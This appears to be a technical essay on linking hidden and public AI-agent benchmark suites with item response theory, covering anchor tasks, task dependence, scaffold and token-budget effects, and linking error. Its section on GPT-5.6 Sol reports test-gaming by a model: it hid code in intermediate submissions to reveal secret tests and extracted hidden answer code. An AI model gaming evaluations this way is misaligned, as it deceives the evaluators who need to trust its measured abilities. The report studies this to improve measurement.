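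Newer coding suites vary widely. The table uses counts from *MemTrace* (2026), a paper on memory for coding agents, and from METR. The last column applies the formula, assuming ρ = 0.3 and equal groups, so it is only illustrative and makes suites with uneven groups look better than they are.

| Suite | Tasks | Groups | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 | 91 repositories | 105 |
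| SWE-EVO | 48 | 7 projects | 17 |
| SWE-Milestone | 98 graded stages | 7 itineraries | 20 |
| METR's suite | about 230 | about 80 families | 147 |

Across the 30 benchmarks in *Messier*, 11,891 tasks share 2,495 environments, an average of nearly five tasks each.

METR's families contain 1 to 20 similar tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method of weighting each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of 16 times. By the formula above, this is about the right weight if tasks in such a family correlate at 0.2. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) found that dropping the weights changes METR's estimates by less than 10%.

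A few similar tasks can still change an estimate a great deal. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans about 12 hours. Without the suite's public tasks, the estimate fell to about 7 hours. Almost all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning tasks about optimisation. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 seems especially good at optimisation in general. If that general skill explains the results, the five tasks are closer to one piece of evidence about Opus 4.6 than to five independent ones.

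### Looking for dependence with Q3

Wendy Yen's Q3 statistic measures dependence between two tasks by correlating their residuals from an IRT fit across all agents. For example, an agent with a predicted 70% chance of passing a task has a residual of +0.3 if it passes and −0.7 if it fails. If the tasks are independent, Q3 should be close to zero.

Analysts often investigate task pairs with an absolute Q3 above 0.2, although *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) notes that thresholds vary widely. A threshold of 0.2 is far too low when there are few agents. With eleven agents, more than half of independent task pairs would exceed it by chance. With the 134 agents in the SWE-bench Verified table that Stanford AIMS Lab describes, only about 2% would.

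*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) sets its threshold by simulation instead. The researchers had 48 model outputs per prompt, each judged against several criteria. They simulated results in which the criteria were independent, ran the same analysis on them, and flagged only pairs in the real data with a Q3 beyond the simulated 95th percentile. This still flags 5% of independent pairs, or 39 of the 780 pairs among 40 independent anchors. A custodian with few agents would do better to compare the average Q3 within repositories with the average between them.

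No one appears to have published a test of local independence on agents' task results. The nearest evidence is for short questions, where Li and colleagues found average Q3 values close to zero on three question sets, and only about 1% of pairs above 0.2 on ARC and HellaSwag. They attribute these pairs to shared templates or overlapping topics. This is reassuring for question sets, but agent tasks can also share a repository, a set of tools or a chain of steps. SWE-bench Verified has enough public results to run the test on agents.

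### Choosing a remedy

Q3 only finds dependence, and the right response depends on the cause:

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Shared repository or environment | Testlet model with many agents, bootstrap by repository with few |
| Staged task | Score the chain as one graded task |
| Broken tool | Repair it and rerun the group, or leave the results blank |
| Memory carried between tasks | Clear it, or treat the whole sequence as one unit |
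| Repeated attempts | Keep them together as one task's results |

A testlet is a group of tasks with a shared effect. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, used a testlet model for 17 language models that graded pupils' answers. Many answers belonged to the same question, so the team added a term u for how well each model graded that question's answers compared with its general ability:

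P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b + u)))

For agents, u could be an agent's advantage in a particular repository. An agent with θ = b has a 50% chance of passing a task in an average repository, but 73% where u = 1 and 27% where u = −1. The model is a special case of the bifactor model, so it also describes a suite that needs several abilities. Eleven agents and eight repositories give 88 values of u to estimate from 440 anchor results. Cong and colleagues constrain these estimates with a penalty that pulls u towards zero more strongly than it pulls ability or difficulty.

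Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted a related statistical model to 29,923 agent runs on nine benchmarks, with a separate effect for each language model on each benchmark. They project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of ranking language models across diverse tasks from about 0.44 to 0.75. This supports choosing varied anchor tasks. But the analysis groups tasks only by benchmark, so it can't measure how strongly tasks from one repository depend on each other.

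For staged tasks, a shared effect is a poor description, because the dependence runs in one direction. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017) found a Q3 of 0.51 between two physics questions, the second of which built on the first. The researchers merged each such pair into a single question with several possible scores, using the graded response model:

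P(at least k steps completed) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

Here b_k is the ability at which an agent has a 50% chance of completing at least k steps. An early failure then counts once, as a low score. If each stage of SWE-Milestone builds on the agent's own earlier code, its 98 stages would become seven graded tasks. Each would give more information than a pass/fail task, but seven is very few anchors for linking the suites.

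A bootstrap needs no model of how tasks depend on one another. The custodian draws eight repositories at random from its eight, allowing repeats, and recalculates the link from their anchors. After thousands of draws, the spread of the results estimates the linking error. Kwa and colleagues resample task families, then tasks within families, then runs. Resampling in this way corrects the margin of error but not the estimate itself, so an unusual repository still skews the link. With only eight repositories, the margin is also rough, and on average about 6% too small.

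### More attempts or more tasks

Running an agent on the same task again reduces the effect of luck on that task's result, but it does not show how the agent would do on other tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates differences between tasks from inconsistency between attempts at the same task. It uses the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks.

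In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated office software, this correlation was 0.48. By the same formula as for anchors, 80 attempts split evenly across 20 tasks give as much information about an agent's average success rate as 33 attempts at different tasks. If the 80 attempts are split across ten tasks, they give as much as 18. Unlimited attempts at one task give about as much as two. ClawsBench therefore resamples whole tasks when it calculates its margins of error.

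The penalty is smaller on a calibrated scale, because part of the 0.48 comes from differences in difficulty that IRT already takes into account. The rest comes from an agent's aptitude for particular tasks. One of METR's alternative models allows for this by letting the agent's true chance of success on each task vary around the predicted chance. METR assumed a variation equivalent to a correlation of 0.1, at which eight attempts at a task count as 4.7 independent ones.

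CWE-bench's Rasch fit treats an agent's four attempts at a task as independent once ability and difficulty are known. Under that assumption, an agent with an even chance of passing a task should pass either all four attempts or none 12.5% of the time. A much higher share would mean that the fit is less precise than it appears, and anyone can check this in the 4,400 published attempts. *Agent psychometrics* avoids the problem in its main analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 by reducing each agent's attempts at a task to one majority result. This discards information, because three passes out of five count the same as five.

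Repeated attempts at the same task can still help a custodian tell whether a surprising anchor result was luck. Hardy and colleagues could not separate luck from an agent's special aptitude for a task, because their data rarely include repeated runs. But a custodian that can do more runs should usually use them on new tasks, preferably from new repositories.

The right margin of error depends on the comparison. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives intervals for how far an estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. These are too wide for judging whether a rerun on the same tasks differs from the first run, so METR compared such runs task by task. A claim that a hidden score equals a public one covers different tasks, so its margin must include the variation between tasks and between groups of tasks.

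## Whether agents are tested under the same conditions

An anchor task can link two suites only if agents attempt it under the same conditions in both. Two evaluators might give the same public task to the same model, but one allows an hour and the other ten minutes. The task is harder under the shorter limit, so anyone who links the suites without accounting for this will treat the effect of the time limit as a difference between the suites.

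### What has to match

| Condition | How a mismatch can change a result |
|---|---|
| Model version | A provider can update a model without renaming it, serve a compressed copy, or add a filter that blocks security tasks |
| Scaffold | Instructions, memory and retry rules can help or hinder a model |
| Tools and internet access | An agent with internet access can look up a published fix |
| Token and time budget | An agent may run out before it finishes, and under a time limit a slow server makes this more likely |
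| Number of attempts | The best of five attempts scores higher than the first |
| Container versions | A container packages the software a task needs, and an updated library can break the task |
| Scoring code | One version of the tests may accept a solution that another rejects |

Even matching the model version takes some care. For its July 2026 evaluation, CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because the developer seemed to serve that version to users. It then reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check its setup. It tested Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off, although the public versions have them on. An outsider who runs the public versions on security tasks may therefore get lower scores.

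### Splitting ability between model and scaffold

Public results come from many scaffolds. If an evaluator could measure a scaffold's contribution separately, a custodian could correct for it instead of rerunning every agent. *Agent psychometrics* proposes a Rasch model in which an agent's ability is the sum of two parts:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)))

The researchers used public results for individual tasks from four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO. In GSO, an agent has to make a program run at least 95% as fast as an expert did.

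They tested two kinds of prediction. In the first, they hid some tasks and predicted their difficulty from the task description, the reference solution, the tests and the code repository. A language model rated each task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs, and a regression estimated difficulty from these ratings and a numerical summary of the text. In the second, they hid some combinations of model and scaffold, using only those whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data.

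The table gives the area under the curve (0.5 is chance). The figures in brackets are for simple baselines, which predict results on hidden tasks from the agent's average success rate and results on new pairs from the task's average success rate.

| Benchmark | Hidden tasks | New model–scaffold pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.84 (0.72) | 0.93 (0.85) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.79 (0.73) | 0.92 (0.84) |
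| GSO | 0.79 (0.72) | – |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.76 (0.66) | – |

GSO and SWE-bench Pro have no figures for new pairs of model and scaffold because each benchmark ran every model with a single scaffold. On the other two benchmarks, the predictions for new pairs are almost as good as those of a Rasch model fitted to all the results, which reaches 0.949 and 0.935.

### Whether the two parts simply add up

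If the sum were exactly right, a scaffold would add the same number of logits to every model's ability on every task. Suppose the custodian's scaffold adds 0.3 and a public evaluator's scaffold adds −0.5. Every model's ability would then be 0.8 logits higher in the custodian's tests. The custodian could add 0.8 to each ability estimated from the public results and use the adjusted estimates as if it had run the tests itself. This would make thousands of leaderboard results available for the link.

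The high scores for new pairs don't establish that scaffold effects are constant, because a formula in which they depend on the model scored almost as well. The researchers also tried other ways of combining the two parts on SWE-bench Verified. The sum scored 0.939, and taking the larger part scored 0.937. For a model at 2, improving the scaffold from −0.5 to 0.5 adds one logit under the sum and nothing under the maximum.

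The data are also sparse. In the fit to all four benchmarks, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once. If such a scaffold suits its one model unusually well, the fit attributes the whole advantage to the scaffold, because there are no other results for that scaffold to correct the estimate. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, each model is paired with only three scaffolds on average.

A further experiment on 30 new pairs is more useful for linking. On average, the sum missed the ability estimated from the full SWE-bench Verified by 0.79 logits, or about 137 points on CAISI's scale, where the published margins for single models are mostly around 28. Some of the error comes from poor estimates of the two parts, so it doesn't prove that they interact, but a custodian who relied on the sum would face the whole error whatever its cause. Running about ten randomly chosen tasks gives an equally accurate estimate.

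None of the formulas allows a scaffold to help with some tasks more than others, which is the most important thing to know when linking test suites. The Duke University scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, for example, made Claude Opus 4.6 almost perfect on a variant of one environment but didn't help it on another. The researchers who used the additive split warn that its two parts may stop being independent as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds. The split is a good way to predict which attempts will succeed, but it can't replace running the anchors with the custodian's own scaffold.

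### How scores change with the budget

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of larger token budgets. The team, mostly from AISI, ran three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5 on five benchmarks with one simple scaffold. When an agent's working text grew too long, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. Agents could also reconsider and resubmit their answers. The table compares a typical published limit with the study's.

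| Benchmark | Typical limit, tokens | Study's limit, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Budgets may matter more for coding than the small gains in the first two rows indicate, because the typical limits there are the top of a range and the study raised them by less than a factor of two. Some published SWE-bench Pro runs stop after 50 steps, which the team estimates at about 473,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

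Letting agents resubmit affected success rates on every benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, the average success rate rose from about 53% on the first submission to 67% when any correct submission counted, a gain of about 0.6 logits. Public leaderboards for that benchmark usually allow one submission, so a custodian that allowed several would make the same tasks look much easier.

Scores also depend on how a budget is divided. When any correct attempt counts as a success, making ten short attempts instead of one long one raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-bench Pro. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts.

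McFadyen and colleagues focus on the size of these gains rather than on how often models change places, but their results suggest that the distances between models change more readily than the order. On Terminal-Bench, FrontierMath and a set of 71 security challenges, newer models tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens. They were usually ahead already, so a larger budget mostly widened their lead. Older models tended to gain more from repeated short attempts, which narrows the lead. Either change might invalidate a link between test suites even if the ranking stays the same.

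### Long hidden tasks and short anchors

Suppose a custodian limits every agent to 500,000 tokens per task when calibrating its link. The anchors are short repairs, which agents either finish well within the limit or can't do at all. The hidden tasks are long projects, and raising the limit to 5 million tokens makes them 1.5 logits easier.

In the earlier five-anchor example, an agent at 0.7 on the hidden scale scores 63% on the hidden tasks. Its position converts to 1.2 on the public scale, which corresponds to 70% on the anchors. If the custodian now tests this agent with the larger budget, its hidden score rises to 86%. The old link converts that score to 2.7 on the public scale and predicts 89% on the anchors, but the agent would still solve only 70% of them because extra tokens don't help with short repairs.

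The custodian could recalibrate with the larger budget. If every agent gained the same 1.5 logits, the hidden tasks would count as easier, the shift between the scales would change from 0.5 to −1.0, and the agent's score would again convert to 1.2. But if newer agents make better use of the extra tokens on long tasks, a shift estimated from older agents overstates the newer agents' public scores. The hidden scores then also depend on the ability to make progress over a long run, which the short anchors don't measure.

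A custodian can check for this by including some long anchors and recording how many tokens each agent has used when it finishes a task. One run with a limit of 5 million tokens then shows which tasks the agent would have finished within 500,000, unless the agent knows its limit and paces itself.

### CAISI's settings and public leaderboards

In the May evaluation, CAISI ran its agent tasks with the ReAct agent from Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. ReAct is a simple loop in which a model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and continues. CAISI allowed 1 million weighted tokens for each PortBench task and 500,000 for each SWE-bench Verified task. (A weighted count gives different kinds of token different weights.)

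Different token budgets for the two benchmarks are reasonable, since rewriting a whole tool takes more work than fixing a bug, and CAISI controlled scaffolds and budgets to compare models. But the difference makes scores on the two benchmarks harder to compare. If strong models often ran out of tokens on SWE-bench Verified, the lower limit would hold their scores down, which might partly explain why models' scores are so close together there.

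CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompt, scaffold and token budget. Its July report also describes a version with 489 problems instead of the original 500. CAISI's link therefore ties PortBench to SWE-bench Verified as CAISI runs it. If a model scored 74% with CAISI and 80% on a leaderboard, the difference would be about 0.34 logits. An outsider who combined the two sources would build that error into the link.

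An outsider often can't correct for such differences because evaluators don't publish their settings. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources for the benchmarks in their study, including model reports and leaderboards. Of these, 69% did not report a token limit, 77% a time limit, and 46% how many submissions an agent could make.

Leaderboard results therefore can't simply serve as anchor data. The custodian should run the shared agents on the public tasks itself, with the scaffold and limits it uses for the hidden suite. *Agent psychometrics* gives $350–500 as the average cost of running one agent on SWE-bench Verified, so a dozen agents would cost about $4,200–6,000. The custodian can then compare its results with the leaderboard's. A single correction is reasonable if every agent scores about 0.3 logits lower in the custodian's tests, but not if one agent scores a logit lower and another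 scores the same.

### Floors and ceilings

Scoring can differ even when everything else matches. In the Rasch model and the 2PL, a very weak agent's chance of success approaches zero and a very strong agent's approaches 100%. Two further parameters relax these limits:

P(success) = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The three-parameter model (3PL) estimates the floor and fixes the ceiling at 1. The four-parameter model (4PL) estimates both. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the floor is about 25%, because a pupil who knows nothing can guess. An agent can rarely guess a software repair, but it might pass by reading the answer from a file or exploiting weak tests. Tests that reject some correct solutions lower the ceiling, as in the flawed SWE-bench tasks.

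Take an invented task with b = 1 and a = 1:

| Scoring | Weak agent, θ = −1 | Strong agent, θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 12% | 88% |
| Floor of 30% | 38% | 92% |
| Ceiling of 80% | 10% | 70% |

The floor mainly raises the weak agent's score, while the ceiling mainly lowers the strong agent's. If all the anchors had this floor and the custodian fitted a Rasch model with b fixed at 1, the model would estimate the weak agent's ability at about 0.5 instead of −1. With the ceiling, it would estimate the strong agent's ability at about 1.9 instead of 3. If the hidden tasks are scored soundly, these errors carry over into the link.

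A dozen agents are far too few to estimate a floor and a ceiling for every task. The custodian can measure scoring faults more directly by submitting an empty answer, which should fail, and several independently written correct solutions, which should all pass.

The 3PL also assumes that each task has the same floor for every agent. That is reasonable for blind guessing, but agents differ in how often they look for a way around a task. An agent that often cheats has a higher floor than an honest agent of the same ability, so giving each task its own floor wouldn't correct the comparison between the two agents.

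### GPT-5.6 Sol's three results

In June, METR (2026) found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies to improve a result. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold.

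METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. On the line Liu and colleagues fitted between difficulty and human time, that is a difference of almost four units of difficulty, although 270 hours is far beyond the range METR considers reliable. The scoring rule can also change the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both.

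Each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure understates ability if the agent could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It believes, partly because of other scores that OpenAI shared, that the model's software and research abilities are not significantly beyond those of the best existing models.

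To link two suites, both must use the same rule on cheating and put the same effort into detecting it. If a custodian reads every hidden attempt and fails those that cheat, while a public leaderboard accepts anything that passes the tests, a cheating agent will seem to do badly on hidden tasks. Using the same rule may not be enough if one suite offers more opportunities to cheat. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats, so changing the scaffold can alter the floor as well as the agent's ability.

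### One scaffold for all, or the best for each

When the scaffold and budget are fixed, differences between scores come from the models and from how well the scaffold suits each one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations under the same protocol over a wide, shared range of budgets. However, a plain scaffold may understate what a model can do. In an extreme example, GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a scaffold that used its provider's memory features.

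For some decisions, full performance matters more than comparability. A government that wants to know whether an agent could break into a power company's network should assume that an attacker will use a good scaffold and a large budget, so a low score from a simple loop would be falsely reassuring.

It is hard to know which scaffold is best, though. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.5 did worse with Claude Code, its developer's own scaffold, than with at least four others. If each developer tunes its own setup, the scores also depend on how much effort each puts into tuning. And a commercial scaffold may send the text of hidden tasks to its maker's servers, which exposes the suite to another company.

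To link the two suites, a custodian must run each agent, meaning a model with its scaffold, in the same form on both, but different models can use different scaffolds. The custodian can calibrate the link with one fixed scaffold and add a developer's preferred setup as another agent, as long as that setup is also run on the anchor tasks. Suppose the added agent's hidden score converts to 2.4 on the public scale, but its anchor results put it at 1.6. If the gap is larger than chance would explain, the preferred scaffold probably helps more with the hidden tasks than with the public ones, and the custodian should report the two results separately instead of converting one into the other.

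## How many anchor tasks and agents a link needs

A custodian has to run every anchor task on every agent in the link under matched conditions, so it will want to know how few tasks and agents are enough. Exam boards' rules of thumb for the number of anchors assume far more test-takers than any custodian has agents.

### Rules of thumb from exams

Kolen and Brennan suggest that anchors should make up about 20% of a test. Another common version of the rule sets a minimum of 20 questions. By the percentage, a hidden suite of 150 tasks, the size of CWE-bench's, needs 30 anchors, and a suite of 40 tasks needs eight. The minimum would raise the smaller suite's requirement to 20.

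Thousands of pupils may answer each exam question, so an exam board knows its anchors' difficulties almost exactly and can expect most of them to stay the same. Four or five anchors can then give a fairly accurate estimate of the shift. Boards use more because a handful of questions can't cover the content of a whole test, and because a single faulty question would distort the estimate too much.

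Sandip Sinharay and Paul Holland argued that anchors need to match the whole test's content but not its range of difficulty. Anchors of medium difficulty link tests about as well as anchors that span the full range, and their total score tends to correlate more strongly with the score on the whole test, so fewer anchors may be enough.

This works best when the two groups have similar abilities, because a task that is moderately difficult for one group may not be for another. If last year's agents have abilities near 0 and half of them pass an anchor, a new agent with an ability of 3 passes it 95% of the time, so the anchor gives less than a fifth as much information about the new agent as about the old ones. A custodian linking old agents to new ones needs anchors whose difficulties lie between the two groups' abilities, or anchors with a wider range of difficulties.

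### A simulation with short tests

Fischer, Rohm and colleagues (2021), in *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests*, point out that the 20% rule was meant for large pools of questions. They simulated a case closer to a small agent suite, with four reading tests of 25 questions each and three, five, seven or nine questions shared between consecutive tests. The simulation imitated a German study that follows pupils through school, with average ability rising from 0 to 0.7, 1.2 and 1.5 logits across the four tests. They ran each condition 100 times, with 500 or 3,000 pupils per test.

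They compared fixed parameter calibration, mean/mean, a weighted version of mean/mean, and concurrent calibration. The first three gave almost identical results. When the questions fitted the Rasch model, estimates of average ability had no consistent error, even with only three anchors. The typical random error was 0.06 to 0.10 logits with 500 pupils and 0.03 to 0.04 with 3,000. Adding anchors reduced this random error, especially in the smaller samples.

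The team then let the questions' discrimination vary slightly around one, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The links tended to underestimate the pupils' progress a little, except with nine anchors, and errors built up from test to test only with three. Fischer and colleagues therefore recommend using more than 20% of the test as anchors when the questions fit the model imperfectly. They suggest seven anchors and call this 36% of the test, but seven of 25 questions is 28%. The 36% figure matches nine anchors, which their results also support.

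Concurrent calibration failed to reach a solution in about half of the 1,600 simulated data sets, so the team left it out of the comparison. Benton and Carroll recommend it as a default for joining two exam forms, not for linking a chain of four with few anchors. A custodian that updates its suite every year would build such a chain.

Weighted mean/mean gives more weight to anchors whose difficulties have smaller standard errors. This could help with agent suites, where the hardest anchors are poorly estimated, but the paper's formula weights each test's difficulties separately, which can create a false shift between the scales. Suppose two anchors have difficulties of 0 and 3 on both scales, so the true shift is zero. If the public calibration weights them equally and the hidden calibration weights the easy one three times as heavily as the hard one, the weighted averages are 1.5 and 0.75,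 which gives a false shift of 0.75. The custodian should use one weight per anchor, based on the standard error of the difference between its two difficulties.

The simulated anchors also suited both groups of pupils and never changed in difficulty, so the results are good evidence about estimation error in short tests but no evidence about drift.

### The error of an average shift

To calculate the linking error for a custodian with few agents and imperfect anchors, suppose the custodian uses mean/mean with A fixed at 1. The difference between each anchor's public and hidden difficulties is then an estimate of the shift B.

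Part of the error in each difference comes from having few agents. An attempt with success probability P provides P(1 − P) units of information about a task's difficulty, which is 0.25 when P is 50%. With 30 agents, the variance of the estimated difficulty is 1/(30 × 0.25) ≈ 0.13. The anchor's difficulty is estimated separately in each calibration, so the sampling variance of the difference is about 0.27.

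The rest comes from anchor drift. If the anchors' changes in difficulty have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, they add a variance of 0.25. Averaging over n independent anchors divides the total by n:

linking error = √((sampling variance + drift variance) / n)

With 20 anchors, the linking error is √((0.27 + 0.25)/20) ≈ 0.16 logits. The 95% margin is about twice that, or ±55 points on CAISI's scale. Reducing the linking error to 0.10 logits takes about 52 anchors.

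The table gives the linking error in logits for other numbers, assuming the same drift and success near 50%.

| Independent anchors | 10 agents per calibration | 30 agents | 100 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

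Adding anchors reduces the link's error more than adding agents does, because extra agents don't reduce drift. With 20 anchors and 30 agents, the error is 0.16. Doubling the agents in both calibrations lowers it to 0.14, while doubling the anchors lowers it to 0.11 with the same number of extra anchor runs. Adding anchors also avoids showing the hidden tasks to more companies.

The calculation supports Sinharay and Holland's preference for anchors of medium difficulty. If agents pass the anchors 10% of the time, each attempt provides 0.09 units of information instead of 0.25, and the custodian needs about 100 anchors to reach an error of 0.10.

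The drift of 0.5 logits is an assumption, but a custodian can estimate the actual drift from its own results. Suppose the differences for 20 anchors have a standard deviation of 0.72 (a variance of 0.52). Subtracting the sampling variance of 0.27 leaves 0.25, which corresponds to a drift of 0.5. The differences in the earlier five-anchor example all lay between 0.4 and 0.6, which is much less variation than a custodian should expect. With 30 agents in each calibration, sampling error alone would give them a standard deviation of about 0.5, and agreement as close as in the example would require roughly 800 agents per calibration.

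### What the formula leaves out

The formula is for independent anchors, but tasks from the same repository are not independent. In the earlier example, 40 anchors from eight repositories were equivalent to only 18 independent ones.

It also assumes that drift varies randomly from anchor to anchor. Adding anchors does not reduce drift that they all share, or the effect of a consistent difference in time limits or scaffolds.

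Fixing A at 1 leaves out any error in the unit. If the correct value is 1.1, an agent 2 logits above the point where the two scales agree is placed 0.2 logits too low, which is more than the linking error of 0.16.

Repeated attempts by the same agents reduce the linking error, but by less than the same number of attempts by new agents would. With CWE-bench's eleven agents in each calibration and one attempt per anchor, the linking error for 20 anchors is 0.22 logits. Four attempts per anchor would reduce it to 0.15 if they were as informative as attempts by different agents. The actual error lies between these values, because an agent with an unusual aptitude for a task has it on every attempt.

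The formula covers only the linking error. An agent that attempts 150 independent hidden tasks, with about a 50% chance of success on each, also has a standard error of about 0.16 logits from its own results. Combining this with a linking error of 0.16 gives its public equivalent a standard error of √(0.16² + 0.16²) ≈ 0.23 logits.

### Anchor points are not anchor tasks

Some studies of AI benchmarks report that a few dozen questions from a benchmark are enough to predict a model's total on it, and some call those questions "anchor points". These anchor points don't connect the benchmark to any other.

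*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes how the original method works. An evaluator takes results from models that have answered every question and groups the questions on which the same models tend to succeed. The evaluator then picks the most central question from each group and weights it in proportion to the group's size. A new model answers only these questions, and the weighted average of its scores predicts its full score. A related method, tinyBenchmarks, forms the groups from IRT parameters.

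Bowyer and colleagues treat the problem as ordinary regression, using results on a few questions to predict the total. Predictions improved greatly when they kept the questions chosen by the older methods but replaced the weighted average with a regression. Their own selection method favours questions whose results are informative about the total but not about each other. With 30 reference models and 5% of the questions, it predicted scores and rankings better than the older methods, but it did poorly with very few reference models.

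In 2025, Guanhua Zhang, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt had already found that a random sample of questions combined with a regression beat most of the specialised methods. Bowyer and colleagues have since beaten that random baseline, which weakens the case against careful selection. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also found that all the methods depend on the new model resembling the reference models, and that accuracy falls sharply when the new model is better than every reference model. This problem is more serious for a custodian, because a hidden suite is usually built to test the newest and strongest agents.

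A set of anchor points may still be a sensible place to look for anchor tasks, since it covers the public suite efficiently. But a question can predict the public total well because its answer has leaked along with the rest of the benchmark, and such a question is a bad anchor task.

### Rankings survive better than scores

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested small subsets of agent tasks using results from eight benchmarks, with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Its rule is to keep only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents passed, since attempts at these tasks give the most information about ability.

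The rule removed 44–70% of the tasks on seven of the eight benchmarks. The eighth, SciCode, had only four tasks in the range, too few for the rule to work. On the other seven, the shorter suites ranked agents in almost the same order as the full suites, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.99, even for new scaffolds and later agents.

Predicting the full scores was much harder. Ndzomga measures these predictions with R², the share of the variation in scores that they explain. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the average R² was 0.90 when he held out one agent at a time, 0.65 when he held out every agent with a particular scaffold, and 0.54 when he held out a random fifth of the agents. The corresponding rank correlations were 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because the best method was chosen after seeing the results.

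Predictions can rank agents correctly and still have a negative R². For example, say three agents with a new scaffold score 30%, 40% and 50% on the full suite. The scaffold helps them more on the short suite than on the full one, so their predicted scores are 40%, 50% and 60%. The ranking is perfect, but R² is −0.5 because the predictions have larger squared errors than predicting the mean of 40% for every agent. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, R² for unseen scaffolds was negative while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

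Ndzomga concludes that evaluators should report rankings from short suites, and that his method is unsuitable for claims about absolute capability. It is therefore also unsuitable for showing that a score on the hidden suite equals a score on the public one.

Ndzomga's results also suggest that the hardest public tasks make poor anchors, though a custodian with strong agents may want to use them. When he chose the hardest tasks, the average rank correlation fell to 0.64 and R² to −3.4, because most agents failed nearly all of them. The middle range of difficulty has to be recalculated as agents improve, though, and on Terminal-Bench the chosen tasks became less suitable within a few months.

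### How many tasks place a new agent

Once a scale exists, an evaluator needs few tasks to place a new agent on it. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* tested this with 107 agents on SWE-bench Verified and 65 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. For each agent, the researchers removed all others built on the same model family, fitted a 2PL model to the rest, and predicted the agent's full score from one, five or 20 tasks. They chose the tasks either at random or adaptively, running the most informative task at each step. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

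| Tasks run | SWE-bench Verified, random | SWE-bench Verified, adaptive | Terminal-Bench 2.0, random | Terminal-Bench 2.0, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 13.7 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 9.7 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

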